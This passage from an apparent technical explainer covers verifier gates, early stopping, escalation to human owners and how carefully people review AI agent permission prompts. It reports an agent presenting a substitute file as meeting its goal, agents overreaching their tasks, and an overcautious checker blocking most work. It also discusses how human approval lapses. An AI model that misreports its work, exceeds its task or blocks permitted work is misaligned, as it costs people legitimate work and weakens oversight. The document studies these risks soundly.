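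Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 checks with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in success. This rate doesn't measure reliability, because one burst of reporting produced 97.83% of the records, and nearly all of them came from tests and drills. Only 17 came from real work in production, and the verifier accepted nine of those and blocked eight. The records include only a generic reason for the blocks, so it is unclear whether the blocked work was good or bad.

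Of the 69 production tasks in the records, 11 had at least one check, including all four that were completed. The study has no comparison without the gate and no real case of restoring an earlier state. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge all this and claim only that the design makes decisions about completion easier to inspect. They consider the design a poor fit for disposable work, where the paperwork can be more trouble than the errors.

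### The cost of blocking too much

The same system had a second, rule-based checker that gave advice but could not block anything. It classified 1,526 of 2,044 samples as safe, and none of those was a false success. It flagged the other 518 as risky and was right about two of them (0.39%). Nguyen and Tran therefore kept it advisory.

For the refund team, a wrong refusal costs $11.50 and a wrong acceptance costs $200, so blocking is worthwhile if at least 5.4% of the blocks are right. At the advisory checker's rate, the team would spend $5,934 on 516 wrong refusals to avoid two wrong acceptances that would cost $400.

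However, many of the 516 blocks counted as wrong may only be unproven. Only 1,548 samples had a final outcome suitable for comparison, and the checker agreed in all but 22 of those. If "agreed" means that it matched the outcome, at least 494 of the 516 had no such outcome to compare with, and the true rate could be well above 0.39%. Someone would have to review a sample of the blocks to find out, which Nguyen and Tran also recommend.

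A checker can avoid every false success by flagging a quarter of all work, so avoiding them isn't enough to justify giving it a veto. A team should first run a new checker without a veto, have a person review the tasks it would have blocked, and compare the share it was right about with the break-even rate.

A checker with a veto also needs a limit on how long it can hold up the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a limit for the company's coding agent. An automated classifier reviews each action and can block it, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The refund team could likewise send a dispute to the arbiter after the verifier refuses the same claim three times.

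### Handling an early stop

An agent that stops too early doesn't report a problem, so the software has to detect the missing work. *SHIELDA* describes a team that stopped after writing a design document, and recommends checking the end conditions against the whole task, not just the latest step. Agents responsible for later steps can also send signals or follow-up requests to earlier ones to keep them from stopping too soon. If it is unclear whether the task is complete, the agent should delay stopping, check again or escalate to a supervisor.

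*SHIELDA* builds each response to a failure from three choices:

- **The immediate action**, such as retrying, asking for clarification or repairing the plan.
- **What happens to the run**, which can continue, skip the step or abort.
- **What happens to the state**, which the software can leave alone, restore to an earlier version or correct by reversing the effects of an action.

For the abandoned design document, a team could repair the plan and continue with the coding agent. It would not need to undo any earlier changes, because the document was sound. If a coder had stopped halfway through a set of test payments, the team might also have to reverse the payments already made.

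Escalation happens either because the chosen response calls for it or because every other remedy has failed. *SHIELDA* lists 48 combinations, four of which escalate to a person. All four then skip the step or abort instead of waiting for the person's answer and continuing. A team that adopts the scheme therefore has to add the awaiting-input state.

The researchers tested only one case, which they had designed to fail and which didn't involve early stopping. They asked AutoPR, an agent that proposes code changes, to add a reviewer to a proposal and mention the review in a project file. The agent planned to edit a protected file, and the hosting service refused the change. The researchers traced the refusal to the plan, partly by reading the logs by hand, and told the agent to plan again without touching protected files.

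This time the agent wrote a new file asking the reviewer for a review. *SHIELDA* presents this as meeting the original goal, but the request was to add a reviewer, and the username the researchers chose began with "nonexistent-user". The agent would have done better to end by asking the user whom to add than by making a successful proposal.

### When to ask

Asking also takes a person's time, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the cost of that labour against the cost of an error. If an answer takes $10 of the owner's time and a wrong decision costs $200, the team should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%, assuming the owner decides correctly.

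An agent may misjudge its chance of deciding correctly. On tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, overconfident models went ahead with decisions they should have escalated, while underconfident models escalated decisions they could have made themselves. The tendency varies by model, so a team should measure it again when changing models.

Developers' preferences suggest some fixed triggers for checking in with a person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

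### The refund team asks its owner

Suppose the refund team has reached turn 55 of 60, and 11 of the 12 tests pass. The twelfth sends two $40 refund requests from one customer within an hour, under different request numbers, and passes only if the code makes a single payment. The coder argues in turn 56 that the test is invalid, because the customer may have bought two items. The tester replies in turn 57 that the second request is a duplicate. Running the code again can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the owner wants.

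The orchestrator uses turn 58 to write to the owner. The software then saves the run and pauses it, with two turns and $0.50 left, so that the agents don't spend the rest while they wait. The owner receives this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | 11 of 12 tests pass on the current version. The run has used 58 of 60 turns and $14.50. |
| Question | If a customer sends two $40 requests within an hour under different numbers, should the service pay both? |
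| Evidence for paying both | In nine of last month's 12 such pairs, the customer had bought two items. |
| Evidence for paying one | In the other three pairs, the customer had asked twice about one item, and the shop lost $120. |
| Deadline | Noon tomorrow. Without an answer, the new version stays out of use. |

The message describes what customers will experience and leaves out the code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

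A plain "approve" or "reject" would be too narrow here. Some existing tools also let a person edit the proposed action or attach comments, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. They base this on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. The owner of the refund service can choose among five decisions:

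| Decision | What happens next | Cost beyond the $15.00 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay one | The coders repair the code in four turns, and the verifier runs all 12 tests | $0.75 |
| Pay both | The tester corrects the twelfth test, and the verifier runs all 12 | None |
| Hold the second request for staff to check | The team estimates the new work and asks for a budget | Not yet known |
| Release the version as it is | The record shows 11 of 12 tests and an exception made by the owner | None |
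| Abandon the work | The orchestrator stops the agents, and the old service stays in use | None |

Paying only one request would save $120 but withhold $360 from last month's customers, so the owner decides to pay both. This changes the requirement, and the tester corrects the test in turn 59. The work still has to pass the gate. In turn 60 all 12 tests pass and the verifier accepts the work, at a total cost of $15.00.

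If the owner doesn't answer by noon, the software sends the question to a deputy whom the owner named before the run. The software never treats a missing answer as acceptance, so if the deputy doesn't answer within a day, it keeps the saved run and leaves the task in the awaiting-input state.

For smaller questions, it is reasonable for an agent to use a default answer when nobody replies in time. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a person which order the customer means and offers fixed choices, with a default if the time runs out. A default like this should be easy to reverse.

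Keeping the new version out of use also costs money. If the old service still pays repeated requests twice, at a loss of $200 a week, waiting two days for a reply costs the shop about $57. An owner who often travels might therefore decide beforehand that a version with 11 passing tests may go into use after a day.

### How carefully people answer

There seem to be no published figures on how often people overrule requests from teams of agents or approve them without proper review. The nearest evidence concerns permission prompts, in which a single agent asks to run a command or open a file.

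Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a controlled study, though, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default. The testers might also have taken more care on their own projects.

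The survey by Wu and colleagues found that even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fewer prompts alone may not make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Setting rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group blocked less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed every action individually. People in the group had approved 133 of the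 148 actions outside the task that went ahead.

People seem to pay more attention when there is something to decide. Users who approved 97% of Anthropic's permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, because plans also give people more to disagree with. An escalation like the refund team's is closer to a plan than to a permission prompt, so people may pay more attention to it, but nobody has tested whether this attention lasts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act in digital and physical settings, similarly concludes that tests of Magentic-UI, a research system with many points for human approval, don't show that such supervision stays effective over long periods or with many tasks.

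A team can measure how often the owner approves requests that should be refused. With the owner's consent, it can occasionally send such a request, for example a proposal to accept a version that fails the double-payment test. If the owner approves three out of ten, the owner's false-accept rate is 30%, and the team should include that rate when it works out whether asking is worth $10.
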